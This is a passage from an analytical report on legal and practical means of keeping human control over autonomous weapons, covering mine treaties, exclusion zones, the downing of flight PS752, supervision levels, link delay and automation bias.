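Fail-safes can fail, and states have agreed how often this may happen in some landmines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps, sets limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that permanently deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work 120 days after delivery.

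If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to self-destruct within the first month, and up to ten may still be able to kill someone after four months. If 1,000 do fail, the back-up has to work in 99 per cent of them. A commander who sets the mines to self-destruct after 30 days cannot assume that the area will be safe on day 31.

The same rates apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside areas that soldiers have marked, monitored and protected, for example with fences. Mines that throw fragments in a limited arc are exempt for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. The protocol sets no failure rates for other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible".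 States could postpone the numerical requirements for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 sets a shorter time limit. It forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines, which drift and explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. The hour starts when control ends, which may be after the mines are laid. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. The convention allows no failure rate, but it let states that lacked suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible". It applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined. According to the historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war, though it has influenced customary law.

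Both treaties show that states can agree on numerical limits for how long a victim-activated weapon remains active. But a time limit does not improve the target profile during that period, so a scattered mine that detonates under 10 kilograms of pressure is equally dangerous to a child for as long as it is active.

### Weapons that change their own settings

All of this assumes that the settings stay as the users left them. Suppose a commander approves a profile for a type of tank, and the weapon's software keeps adjusting it after launch based on what the sensors detect. The enemy's tanks travel with fuel lorries, and after a few hours the profile also matches lorries. The weapon is still within its area and time limits, but the commander approved attacks only on tanks, and nobody has assessed attacks on lorries.

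Article 36 argues that if a weapon changes its target profile after activation, any legal judgement made beforehand no longer relates to how the weapon actually operates. Governments could reply that their review already covered the weapon's ability to do this, so the changes do not make it a new weapon. Article 36 thinks this would defeat the purpose of the review, since what the system classifies as a target is central to any legal assessment. That seems right, because a reviewer who approves a method of learning cannot know what the weapon will have learned by the time it strikes.

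The objection applies only to machine learning that changes the software during an attack. Such a change undermines the settings because nobody has tested the result. If the software could also alter the area or the time limit, the users would have no firm boundaries. Engineers can still train recognition software beforehand, freeze it and test the frozen version. They can also update it between missions, provided that somebody approves the new profile and the users understand it.

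Swarms raise a related problem even if each weapon's settings stay fixed. The ICRC notes that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, patterns that arise from the interaction of many units. Users would have to rely on probabilities for the whole group, and knowing the limits on each drone might be little help in predicting what a hundred of them will do together.

### Legal status is not a sensor reading

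A setting can refer only to something that the system can measure, such as heat, position or elapsed time, but a person's legal status often depends on why they are acting. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If the motive is personal gain, the thief is not taking a direct part in the fighting and remains protected. If the motive is to help the enemy, the thief is taking a direct part, and an attack is lawful for as long as that participation lasts. The thief's movements could be identical in both cases, in which case a more precise sensor would not distinguish between them.

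Better sensors would help with some objects. A system that can recognise soldiers boarding a bus has more relevant information than one that recognises only the bus. But someone still has to decide whether the bus is contributing to military action at that moment, and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

For these reasons, Boulanin and colleagues doubt that settings alone can ensure compliance with the law in most of today's conflicts. At best, they write, such controls may "supplement or support human judgement". They accept that a weapon that attacks only objects might not need live supervision in some narrow circumstances, if its settings and surroundings together make the user certain enough that it will not endanger protected people or objects. A ten-minute search for warships in an empty stretch of sea might qualify. But a commander using a weapon on a road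 out of a besieged town would still need to know who else was there, even if the weapon had a very narrow target profile for tanks.

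## Control over the environment of use

Controls on the environment of use act on the place where a weapon operates, not on the weapon. A commander can choose a place without civilians. Soldiers can alter a place by fencing it off, putting up signs, broadcasting warnings, declaring an exclusion zone for ships or closing the airspace to civilian flights. Someone can also monitor the place so that the commander knows when a planning assumption is no longer true. These measures work quite differently, although Boulanin and colleagues treat them all as one kind of control.

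Choosing an area without civilians disrupts them least, because nobody has to move. But the enemy is often somewhere else. ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina writes in *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, that modern wars rarely bring large numbers of soldiers together on a battlefield, and that fighters without uniforms move and hide among civilians.

Altering the environment can make it safer to use an autonomous weapon in an inhabited area, but it burdens the people who have to leave the area or go around it. It also works only if they receive a warning, understand it and can obey it.

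Monitoring an area protects the people in it only if somebody can act on what is seen. If a drone films a family walking into the area, for example, somebody must be able to turn them back or stop the weapon.

### How it differs from the area setting

A loitering munition with a search area of four square kilometres will strike only inside that area if the setting works, but the setting does not affect who is there. A fence can keep people out. The two kinds of control can be told apart by what happens when they fail. If the area setting fails, the weapon may strike outside the area, whereas if the fence fails, the weapon strikes where it would have struck anyway but more people may be there. In the earlier calculation with tanks and civilian vehicles, a roadblock would reduce the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters without changing its error rate.

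Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that control over the environment overlaps with control over the weapon's parameters. They list strict limits on time and space under both. In practice, a planner often exercises both at once, for example by drawing the search area around a valley that reconnaissance has found to be empty. The distinction still matters, because a munition can stay within its boundary while the valley turns out to contain a camp for displaced people.

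### Four properties of a place

Boulanin and colleagues name four properties that determine how much users can achieve with these measures: predictability, observability, controllability and adversarial character.

Predictability is how well users can foresee who and what will be present during the attack. It depends on the size of the area, whether civilians live or travel there, and how quickly the situation changes. A merchant ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a navy far out at sea with a clear radar picture for 30 kilometres around has a good idea of which ships could arrive during a 20-minute activation. Users can foresee less in a town, where somebody can step out of a doorway at any moment.

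Distance from land matters a great deal, because a commander who assumes the sea is empty of civilians could be badly wrong a few kilometres offshore. According to the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), civilians who flee a conflict by sea often travel in overloaded vessels, and the beaches and ports they leave from may be military zones.

Observability covers users' ability to survey the environment beforehand and to update that survey while the weapon is active, using the weapon's own sensors or other surveillance. A bare desert plain in clear weather is easy to observe, but a town under shelling is hard to observe because the residents may all be in cellars. A planner who took its empty streets to mean an empty town would get the proportionality assessment badly wrong. The law is also unclear about how far from the target this assessment can take place, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac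 list among the questions for states to settle.

Controllability is whether users can keep protected people and objects out of the environment of use. An army's own air base already has a fence and guards who decide who comes in. In a village behind enemy lines, the attacker can drop leaflets or broadcast a warning but cannot close the road.

Boulanin and colleagues include soldiers who are *hors de combat* among the people who must not be at risk. Measures that keep civilians out of an area, such as fences, do not remove the risk to these soldiers, because a tank crew can still surrender inside the area.

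The adversarial character of a place is the extent to which the enemy can interfere with control measures there. In a home port far from the fighting, a warning sign stays where soldiers put it. On a contested front line, the enemy can pull down the sign, shoot at the patrol that comes to replace it and destroy the drone watching the road. It can also jam the link to the weapon, which affects human supervision more than it affects physical barriers such as fences.

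An environment can be predictable, observable or controllable without being all three. The open ocean is fairly predictable but hard to control, because nobody can fence it off and neutral ships have a right to use it. A garrison town may be easy to observe and close off but still unpredictable while people live there. Where users cannot predict, observe or control a place well, Boulanin and colleagues put more weight on the weapon's settings and on human supervision.

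Defenders can usually control the environment of use more easily than attackers. An army usually controls its own bases and a state its own airspace, but an attacker seldom controls the ground it is attacking. This is why the established uses of environmental control, such as fenced minefields and warnings around air-defence systems, are mostly defensive. For an attacker to be sure that a bridge will be free of civilians whenever the weapon strikes, for example, someone would have to stop civilian traffic at both ends. An army that could do that would probably have other ways to stop the enemy from crossing.

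### Civilians who stay in a declared zone

Suppose a navy declares an exclusion zone around its ships, broadcasts the coordinates for two days and then activates an autonomous weapon against surface vessels. On the third day, a fishing boat is still in the zone. The boat remains civilian whether its radio is broken or its crew decided that the catch was worth the risk.

Navies have not always accepted this. *Exclusion zones in the law of armed conflict at sea* (2016) distinguishes three phases. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, zones were modest in size and defensive. In the First World War and several later conflicts, a vessel was considered open to attack simply because it was inside the zone. The third phase began with the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare. Experts and senior officials from 24 countries drafted the Manual, which the ICRC describes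 as non-binding. It is now being revised, according to the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025).

Paragraph 105 of the Manual provides that a belligerent "cannot be absolved of its duties" under IHL by establishing a zone. Under paragraph 106, the same law applies inside and outside the zone, and the zone's size, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The belligerent must declare the zone publicly and must provide safe passage for neutral vessels if the zone seriously obstructs access to a neutral state's ports.

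Under other paragraphs, a merchant ship can become a target by carrying enemy troops, sailing in an enemy convoy or resisting a search. Presence in a zone is not on the list. Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack as long as they obey orders to stop or move out of the way.

A crew that deliberately ignores such an order can therefore put the exemption at risk. Even then, the Manual allows an attack only if the attacker cannot divert or capture the boat and has no other way to exercise military control. The situation must also be grave enough that the boat has become a military objective, or that the attacker can reasonably assume it has, and the expected civilian harm must not be disproportionate. Someone has to assess all of this for the particular boat, which is not possible if a weapon strikes whatever matches the profile of a small vessel.

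In the Falklands War of 1982, Britain declared a total exclusion zone around the islands. *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, describes the zone, taken at face value, as an impermissible "free-fire zone". A human captain can interpret such a declaration more narrowly than it is worded and choose not to fire on a trawler. If planners program an autonomous weapon to treat every vessel in the zone as hostile, they apply the unlawful, literal reading.

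The Manual applies similar reasoning to aircraft. Civil aircraft should avoid dangerous areas and comply with official notices about them. If one enters such an area anyway, military forces should use "all available means" to identify and warn it, even if a notice was issued the day before.

A state that lays armed sea mines must give notice of them, unless the mines can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. It must also record where they are and provide safe alternative routes for neutral shipping on the high seas. Limiting the target profile in this way reduces the need for warnings as a control over the environment of use, but not the need for records or safe routes.

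On land, too, civilians who stay behind after an order to leave remain protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The people most likely to stay are often those least able to leave, such as the bedridden and their carers. A successful evacuation lowers the number of civilians a commander should expect to harm, but the commander must still give full weight to harm to those who remain. The commander also cannot presume that anyone still there is a fighter, because under the law a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

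The ICRC warns that exclusion zones at sea may themselves have severe humanitarian and economic consequences, since sea routes carry food and other essential goods. A larger zone may keep more ships away from the weapon but also cut off more people on land from supplies.

### Fences around minefields

States have written detailed rules on keeping civilians away from victim-activated weapons. Under Article 5 of the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, soldiers may generally place hand-laid anti-personnel mines without self-destruction and back-up features only in areas that they mark, monitor and fence off. The markings must be durable and visible to a person about to enter. Before abandoning the area, soldiers must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for it.

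The protocol combines all three environmental measures: a chosen location, a barrier and people who keep watch. It also allows for an adversary disrupting them, by releasing soldiers from these duties if enemy action forces them out and makes compliance impossible. The mines then remain active, possibly with nobody to repair the fence.

Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and signs had already failed to protect civilians when states banned anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. States were responding to decades in which armies had often marked mines badly or not at all, and to doubts that better rules would be enough. They could not have been judging how well the stricter rules of 1996 worked, because those rules did not enter into force until December 1998. Armies still rely on barriers and warnings for anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban.

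The comparison with newer weapons is only partly fair, because a mine without a self-destruct mechanism can outlast the fence, the soldiers who built it and the war. A munition with a 20-minute limit needs a cordon for only 20 minutes, and soldiers can stand at the roadblocks throughout, so the cordon does not decay. The short activation does not help if the soldiers cannot reach the road or if they miss a footpath.

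### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) reconstructs what happened, with the caveat that only Iran has full access to the evidence. People operated the missile system, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. It is relevant because the authorities had a simple way to control the environment of use and did not take it.

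At about two in the morning, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. Expecting retaliation, it put its air defences on the highest alert and stationed mobile missile launchers near Tehran's international airport. It left the airspace over Tehran open and did not warn airlines. Flight PS752 took off at 06:12. Less than three minutes later, an operator fired the first of two missiles at the aircraft, probably having mistaken it for a cruise missile.

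The launcher's direction system was probably misaligned, by 105 degrees according to Iran. An airliner climbing away from the airport, which lay to the south-east, would then have appeared to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. Iran also says that the operator fired without the required approval. Canada's investigators knew of nothing that contradicted this, but they also blamed the command structure for failing to notice the misalignment in the hours when other airliners were taking off.

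As a precaution, Iranian air traffic controllers stopped using four routes near the Iraqi border at about 05:15, but PS752 was not due to fly on any of them. The only precaution that applied to this flight was that the military had to approve each departure. According to Iran, it did so for PS752 at 05:55. Someone in the military system therefore knew that a civilian airliner was about to take off. The Canadian investigators could not establish whether that information reached the launcher.

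Closing the airport to departures at any point in the four hours before take-off would have kept PS752 on the ground. It would not have realigned the launcher, repaired the communications between the operator and the command centre, or cleared the airspace immediately. The pilot of another airliner descending towards the airport saw the missiles in flight. Controllers would have had to divert such flights or land them safely while the launchers stayed on alert.

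The Government of Canada concludes that basic preventive measures could have avoided the disaster, but does not separately assess the effect of closing the airspace. It criticises Iran for neither closing the airspace nor notifying airlines. *Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that Iran's own investigators concluded that ineffective risk management had "failed to protect the flight safety". Yet Iran's final report maintained that its assessment of the flight as safe would have been the same with hindsight, which is hard to take seriously after 176 deaths.

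Judged by the four properties, the airspace over Tehran was unusually easy to manage. Airliners file flight plans and appear on civilian radar, and a government can close its own airspace by order. Iran's military misjudged how predictable the airspace was and rated the risk of misidentification near the airport as low. An autonomous launcher with the same fault would have had the same wrong bearing for the airliner. Keeping airliners out of the area protects passengers from that error whether a person or a program acts on it.

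More recent events suggest that governments can act faster. After Iran began missile and drone attacks on Gulf states and Jordan on 28 February 2026, the affected states closed airspace and rerouted flights to protect passengers, according to *ICAO Council recognises Iranian attacks as unlawful acts* (2026) by WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries under attack. WAM also reports widespread disruption to air transport. A government that expects a false alarm has an obvious reason to hesitate before causing such disruption.

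### The judgements that remain

Environmental measures give a commander better grounds for the assumptions behind judgements of distinction, proportionality and precaution, but Boulanin and colleagues state that these measures "do not discharge users" of their duty to make those judgements. If soldiers have searched a valley, closed its two roads and kept them closed, a commander can more reasonably assume that no civilian vehicle will trigger the weapon than if planners have only looked at last week's photographs.

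Even when civilians have left the area, the commander still has to consider whether the objects that could trigger the weapon are military objectives. A tractor does not become a military objective because its owner has left it behind. Proportionality also covers damage to civilian objects such as houses, wells and orchards, which remain after people evacuate. If the munition destroys the only pump that supplies a nearby village, the harm may be excessive even if nobody was there on the day of the strike.

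Keeping watch can make the commander's legal obligations more demanding. If sentries report that residents slip past the roadblocks every evening to feed their animals, the residents' presence is foreseeable, and a commander who activates the weapon at dusk cannot treat the valley as empty. Not posting sentries would be a poor way to avoid this, because the duty to take precautions requires users to do what is feasible to find out who is there.

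Even the best cordon does not remove the duty to suspend an attack. If a sentry reports, ten minutes into a half-hour activation, that a minibus has driven through a roadblock and is heading up the valley, the commander's main assumption no longer holds, and someone has to stop the munition.

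## Control through human–machine interaction

When a sentry sees the minibus driving up the valley, the sentry has to reach the commander, the commander has to decide to stop the munition, an operator has to send the order, and the munition has to receive it and carry it out. If those steps take 40, 20, 10 and 2 seconds (figures invented for illustration), a minibus travelling at 15 metres per second covers almost 1.1 kilometres before the munition responds. The order comes too late if the munition strikes something beside the road before then.

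Users exercise control through human–machine interaction by watching the weapon and approving, vetoing, overriding or stopping what it does. This lets them respond to events that nobody foresaw when choosing the weapon's settings and checking the area.

### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with robotics experts, sets three conditions for effective supervision. The operator must continuously know what is happening, have enough time to intervene, and have a working mechanism for doing so. Boulanin and colleagues list the equipment this requires: sensors, an interface that shows the target and its surroundings, a communication link that can carry raw sensor data, and physical controls such as a joystick or keyboard.

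Each item is of little use without the others. For example, an operator who sees a mistake on a video feed cannot stop it without a way to send commands, and without the feed would have no reason to press a stop button.

An operator's control also depends on how the system displays the target area. A camera shows the operator the scene itself, while other systems process the sensor data and display only the result, such as a tank symbol on a map. An operator who sees only the symbol knows how the software classified the object, but cannot check the classification or see people next to the tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend equipping weapons with both kinds of display in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*.

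An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, as the ICRC points out, so a munition that receives a stop command has to go somewhere, perhaps back to circling or down into an empty field. Operators may also need separate commands for cancelling one strike and for ending the whole mission. If they can only end the mission, they may hesitate to do so over one doubtful match. Every weapon probably also has a point after which nobody can recall it, and the operator has to know that point in advance.

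### In the loop and on the loop

If a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot use force until that person decides it should, whereas a weapon with a person on the loop can attack by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Boulanin and colleagues treat a weapon with a person in the loop as remote-controlled, so an army that uses in-the-loop control for every strike is no longer using the weapon autonomously.

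Such a weapon may still do much by itself. The ICRC gives the example of armed drones that fly and navigate themselves while their crews control the targeting.

The phrase "in the loop" is not very informative without further detail. Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues warn in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, that it could mean only that somebody programmed the weapon for a mission or pressed a button to activate it. They quote British military doctrine from 2017, which holds that British weapons will always be under human control but may operate in automatic modes, with a person involved in setting the parameters. This gives a person control over the weapon's parameters but does not guarantee that anybody is watching when the weapon fires.

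Boulanin and colleagues therefore adapt a more precise scale from the Heinrich Böll Foundation report. Its four levels differ in how much the person deliberates about the target. The last column of the table adds what happens if the person does not respond.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Picks the target and starts every attack | No attack |
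| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Picks from the list | No attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves or refuses the attack | No attack |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks it | Can veto or cancel | The attack goes ahead |

The biggest practical change comes between levels 3 and 4. If the communication link breaks or the operator is distracted, the army loses a target at level 3, but the weapon still strikes at level 4. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, objects that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. A level 4 weapon attacks even while the operator is still deciding whether a vehicle is military, although the law does not presume that the people inside are legitimate targets.

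Sharkey also rejects level 3, because operators who only approve the computer's choice tend to trust it and stop looking for evidence against it. Level 2 could be acceptable if operators have the time and attention to assess the options, though Sharkey worries that they will just take the top target from a ranked list.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the same scale but are more permissive. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions. Level 3 could be enough for known targets that people selected at the planning stage, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also accept it for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas, where the operator would check for anyone who is *hors de combat*. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites and vehicles.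 Loitering, machine learning and swarming are reasons for a higher degree of human control.

The exception for planned targets is reasonable because someone has already deliberated about each one. It would not cover the tank-hunting munition, whose users never chose a particular tank.

### Approval without deliberation

At levels 2 and 3, a person has to act before the weapon can strike, so the weapon is nominally remote-controlled. Boulanin and colleagues accept that description only if the person adequately considers the specific target. If operators approve what the software proposes without scrutiny, these weapons are in effect autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

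An operator may not have time to check every target that software proposes. Suppose the software proposes 240 targets in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes five minutes. One operator can check 96 of them. If the operator approves the other 144 anyway, the software has in practice selected those targets, and the approval step has only delayed the strikes. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, about seven of those 144 strikes will be mistakes that the operator had no time to catch.

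More time would not help an operator who has no independent information. If the screen shows only a box around a vehicle and the word "tank", the operator will know no more when approving after two minutes than after two seconds. Even with good information, people tend to accept what an automated system suggests.

An army could avoid a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons by adding an approval button. According to the ICRC, a SIPRI study found 49 existing weapon systems that fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. It found another 50 in which recognition software advises operators, who then decide on the attack. Any of those 50 would work much like an autonomous weapon if its operators approved the software's proposals without examining them. The equipment may also be nearly identical. Armies use sentry guns that identify people automatically but need human authorisation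 to fire, and manufacturers have offered versions that can fire without it.

Inspecting the weapon therefore would not reveal whether people really control it. Better evidence would come from records of how long operators spend on each proposal, what they could see and how often they refuse. These records would still need careful interpretation, because an operator who almost never refuses may be inattentive or may have very good software.

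### A time budget

How much an operator can deliberate depends first on how many seconds there are. The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures for a ship defending itself against a missile. It assumes that the missile flies straight at the ship at constant speed. The time left for a person is

detection distance ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor lead time

If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship's system needs 10 seconds to track it, and the interceptor has to launch at least 15 seconds before impact. The operator then has 25 seconds to notice the alert, look at the track, consider what else the object might be and decide whether to intercept it.

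At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in just under 17 seconds, so the interceptor would leave about 8 seconds too late even if it launched automatically. The crew would have to detect the missile at 22.5 kilometres to launch the interceptor automatically in time, and at 45 kilometres to give an operator the same 25 seconds as before.

Operators have even less time when several missiles appear at once. With five slow missiles, one operator has an average of five seconds for each. For comparison, Puscas reports that operators of the American Patriot air-defence system in 2003 had 10 seconds to veto what the computer proposed.

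Amoroso and Tamburrini give three examples of defensive systems for which level 4 might be acceptable: the American Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Against a fast missile, however, the operator cannot veto an individual engagement either, and in practice decides only when to switch the automatic mode on and off. This is easier to accept than it would be for other targets because a missile has nobody on board, but the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

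As a partial safeguard, engineers could make the system wait for approval whenever an object is slow enough to give the operator time to respond. With the same figures, the operator has no time only if the object is moving at 600 metres per second or more, which is faster than any airliner in service. An airliner at 250 metres per second would leave 35 seconds. The safeguard depends on early detection, however. If the system first detects the object at 6 kilometres, the operator has no time at 240 metres per second or more, and an airliner could be that fast.

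For a munition searching farmland, the time pressure comes mostly from the design, since a parked tank does not force anybody to respond within seconds. The ICRC suggests safeguards that would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before an attack. For example, the munition might circle for a minute after finding a match. The delay is a military disadvantage because the tank may drive away and enemy air defences have longer to shoot the munition down.

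If the link works and the operator has a minute to decide, the munition could just as well wait for approval. Letting it strike without approval is mainly useful when the link is down or when one operator has too many munitions to review every strike, but a veto offers the least protection in those situations.

### Link delay

Boulanin and colleagues define latency as the time between the user's decision and the weapon's execution of it, which they say can range from milliseconds to minutes. Images also take time to reach the operator, so a remote supervisor loses time in both directions. If the ship's operator in the example sat at a distant headquarters with a two-second delay each way, the 25 seconds would shrink to 21.

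Even when a strike is not urgent, delay creates a period just before it in which the operator can no longer protect anyone. If images arrive two seconds late, the operator needs five seconds to react, and the command takes another two seconds to arrive, any response comes nine seconds after the event. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 135 metres in that time. If it starts driving towards the target in the last nine seconds before the point of no return, the operator cannot react in time to stop the strike. With a delay of ten seconds each way, the period grows to 25 seconds and the distance to 375 metres.

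Civilian robotics engineers often rely on supervision because delays rule out direct control, as in outer space or the deep sea. If a seabed robot hits a rock before its operator can react, the loss may be expensive, but the collision is unlikely to kill a bystander.

An enemy can also cut the link by jamming it. Users have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if that happens, and a fail-safe can carry out their decision. If the weapon continues its mission, the enemy can end human supervision at any time, possibly without intending to. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and the army loses one of its main reasons for using an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues respond that users need stricter limits on the weapon itself where jamming is likely.

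### What the interface has to convey

According to Puscas, a system and its interface should allow operators to observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does. In practice, an operator supervising a weapon needs to know what it has detected, how certain the detection is, what the weapon will do next and how to stop it.

To know what the weapon has detected, an operator must understand the scene as well as see it. Puscas uses a standard model by the researcher Mica Endsley, in which a person first perceives things, then understands what they mean, and then projects what will happen. In the orchard example, the operator would have to see figures under the trees, understand that they are refugees who have stopped to rest, and realise that they will probably still be there when the munition arrives. A close-up of the tank would not be enough even to see the figures.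 Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until a wider view shows a wolf hunting his goats.

A system's certainty is harder to display. Puscas doubts that it helps to tell an operator that something is a legitimate target with 87 per cent probability. The operator still does not know whether 87 per cent is enough or what the other 13 per cent consists of, and may react differently if told that the system is 13 per cent uncertain. But Puscas also cites research in which people performed better when a system gave them information about its uncertainty, including when they had to take over from it.

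These findings are compatible if the operator learns what the uncertainty is about. An operator who reads "vehicle partly hidden by trees" knows where to look, unlike one who sees only a percentage. A percentage based on test scores can also mislead, as in the example of the district with a thousand tractors. A score for how closely a vehicle resembles a tank does not include the chance that its crew is surrendering.

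To know what the weapon will do next, the operator needs to see which mode it is in, how close it is to its limits and whether it is about to attack. Puscas describes proposals for systems that alert the operator when they need input or do not recognise a situation. A countdown to the point of no return would also help by showing the operator how much time is left to decide.

Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and require the weapon to explain why it proposes a target, in terms its operators can understand. In 2019, they acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons that cannot explain their proposals are incompatible with meaningful human control. Puscas is more cautious about explanations, because they take time to read and can persuade an operator who ought to check further. Explanations are probably more useful in training and in reviews after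 a mission than in the last 20 seconds before a strike.

Puscas quotes the 2012 version of a US Department of Defense directive, which requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give traceable feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Puscas warns against taking this as a call for simplicity. Many engineers who study such systems believe that a simple display hides a weapon's complexity without reducing it. A screen with one green light might be easy to read but fail to show the operator that the munition has switched from searching to attacking.

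More information is not always better. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports a study in which remote supervisors found clear and timely information helpful but too many messages distracting.

### How many people it takes

One person may not be able to watch the target, the surroundings and the weapon's own condition at once. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

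people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Under the rule, two drones that each carry a camera and a missile launcher need seven people: two for the vehicles, four for the payloads and one safety officer. A single munition with one payload needs three. If it searches for ten days and its crew works eight-hour shifts, it needs nine, which removes much of the staff savings that might have made it attractive. A swarm of a hundred such munitions would need 201 people at a time.

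Murphy and Burke illustrated their method with urban search and rescue robots, which people use to look into places they cannot easily enter. They worked out what each team member had to look at, and which roles could safely be merged or automated. Too few people might miss errors, while too many would get in each other's way and face unnecessary danger. Boulanin and colleagues write that this research "demonstrated" that an autonomous weapon needs several supervisors. That claim is too strong, because a team exploring rubble with a robot does a different job from a crew supervising a weapon that selects its own targets.

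Studies of other machines have found that one person can oversee several at once. Scholtz, in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, examined how long operators needed to understand a robot's situation and intervene, and concluded that one person could control two semi-autonomous driving robots in desert and woodland. A study reported by the IoT M2M Council found that one person could monitor five self-driving vehicles, and that some supervisors intervened too often when they had only three. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, in *How many Robots is too many?*, reviewed 35 studies of one person controlling several robots and still described information about such systems as scarce.

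None of these ratios transfers directly to weapons. A remote supervisor of cars mostly has to notice that a vehicle is stuck or in danger, whereas a weapon's supervisor may have to judge whether a group of people are soldiers. The rescue rule is still a useful reminder to count the separate things somebody has to watch. For large swarms, no crew of realistic size could consider every strike. Amoroso and colleagues think that a person could at best supervise the swarm as a whole, so an operator might be able to call off the entire attack but not single out one drone heading for a bus.

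### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only once a problem "becomes apparent", and few problems will become apparent if nobody is monitoring the attack. A commander who launched a munition with no camera or communications link could argue that the duty never applied because no new information arrived. Accepting that argument would reward the commander for knowing less, and it would fit badly with the duties to take constant care and all feasible precautions.

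Boulanin and colleagues avoid this result by asking what the user could foresee at launch. If there is a clear risk that circumstances will change after activation and make the planning assumptions wrong, users must still be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon. They conclude that supervision seems necessary in "all but the most static and predictable targeting and conflict environments".

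Circumstances can change after a weapon is activated, so a person may need to cancel the attack. Suppose a commander activates a weapon at six to attack a farmhouse where enemy troops are sleeping. The troops leave at nine, and the family who lives there returns at noon. A narrower target profile would not protect the family, because the house looks the same all day. The search area is correct, and a check for civilians at six would have found none. Somebody who sees the troops leave has three hours to cancel the attack before the family returns, provided the weapon can still receive the order.

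The operator also needs the authority to stop a strike. Having to ask a commander for permission delays the response. An army could allow any operator to suspend a strike at once and require the commander's approval to resume it. Mistakenly suspending an attack on a parked tank usually does little harm compared with a mistaken strike, but if a ship is under missile attack, mistakenly suspending its defence could kill the crew.

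Boulanin and colleagues suggest that, where the enemy cannot interfere, a weapon may need less supervision on the way to the target area than when it is armed and searching. A more basic difficulty, according to the ICRC, is that supervisors need a fairly predictable environment to anticipate what the weapon will do and judge when to intervene. Supervision is therefore hardest in the places that need it most. An operator may have one new arrival to consider in an hour on a quiet road, while in a crowded town something that could change the assessment may happen every few seconds.

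The ICRC considers it most effective to keep target selection and attack under direct human control, even if the machine handles other functions. Similarly, Boulanin and colleagues expect weapons that target people to need close human involvement in all circumstances, and possibly a person to decide on every use of force, because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

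## How well people supervise automated weapons

A supervisor with a clear picture, a working link and enough time to intervene can still let a mistaken strike go ahead. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people are by default bad supervisors of autonomous systems, because human attention is neither constant nor consistent.

The evidence comes mostly from accident inquiries and experiments. Inquiries concentrate on failures, because investigators seldom examine cases in which a crew stopped a bad engagement in time. In the experiments, people usually sit at a computer with nothing at stake. Neither kind of evidence shows how often supervisors of autonomous weapons catch mistakes.

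### Four ways supervision fails

Boulanin and colleagues describe three risks of supervising autonomous systems and a fourth problem that concerns responsibility. For each, the table adds a sign that an observer might recognise it by.

| Failure | What happens | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust (automation bias) | The supervisor relies on the system more than its accuracy justifies | The supervisor approves a false target although contrary information is within easy reach |
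| Under-trust (algorithm aversion) | The supervisor relies on the system less than its accuracy justifies | The supervisor rejects correct outputs and cannot give a reason |
| Loss of awareness when out of the loop | After watching passively, the supervisor cannot work out the situation in time to step in | When the alarm sounds, the supervisor's first question is what the system is doing |
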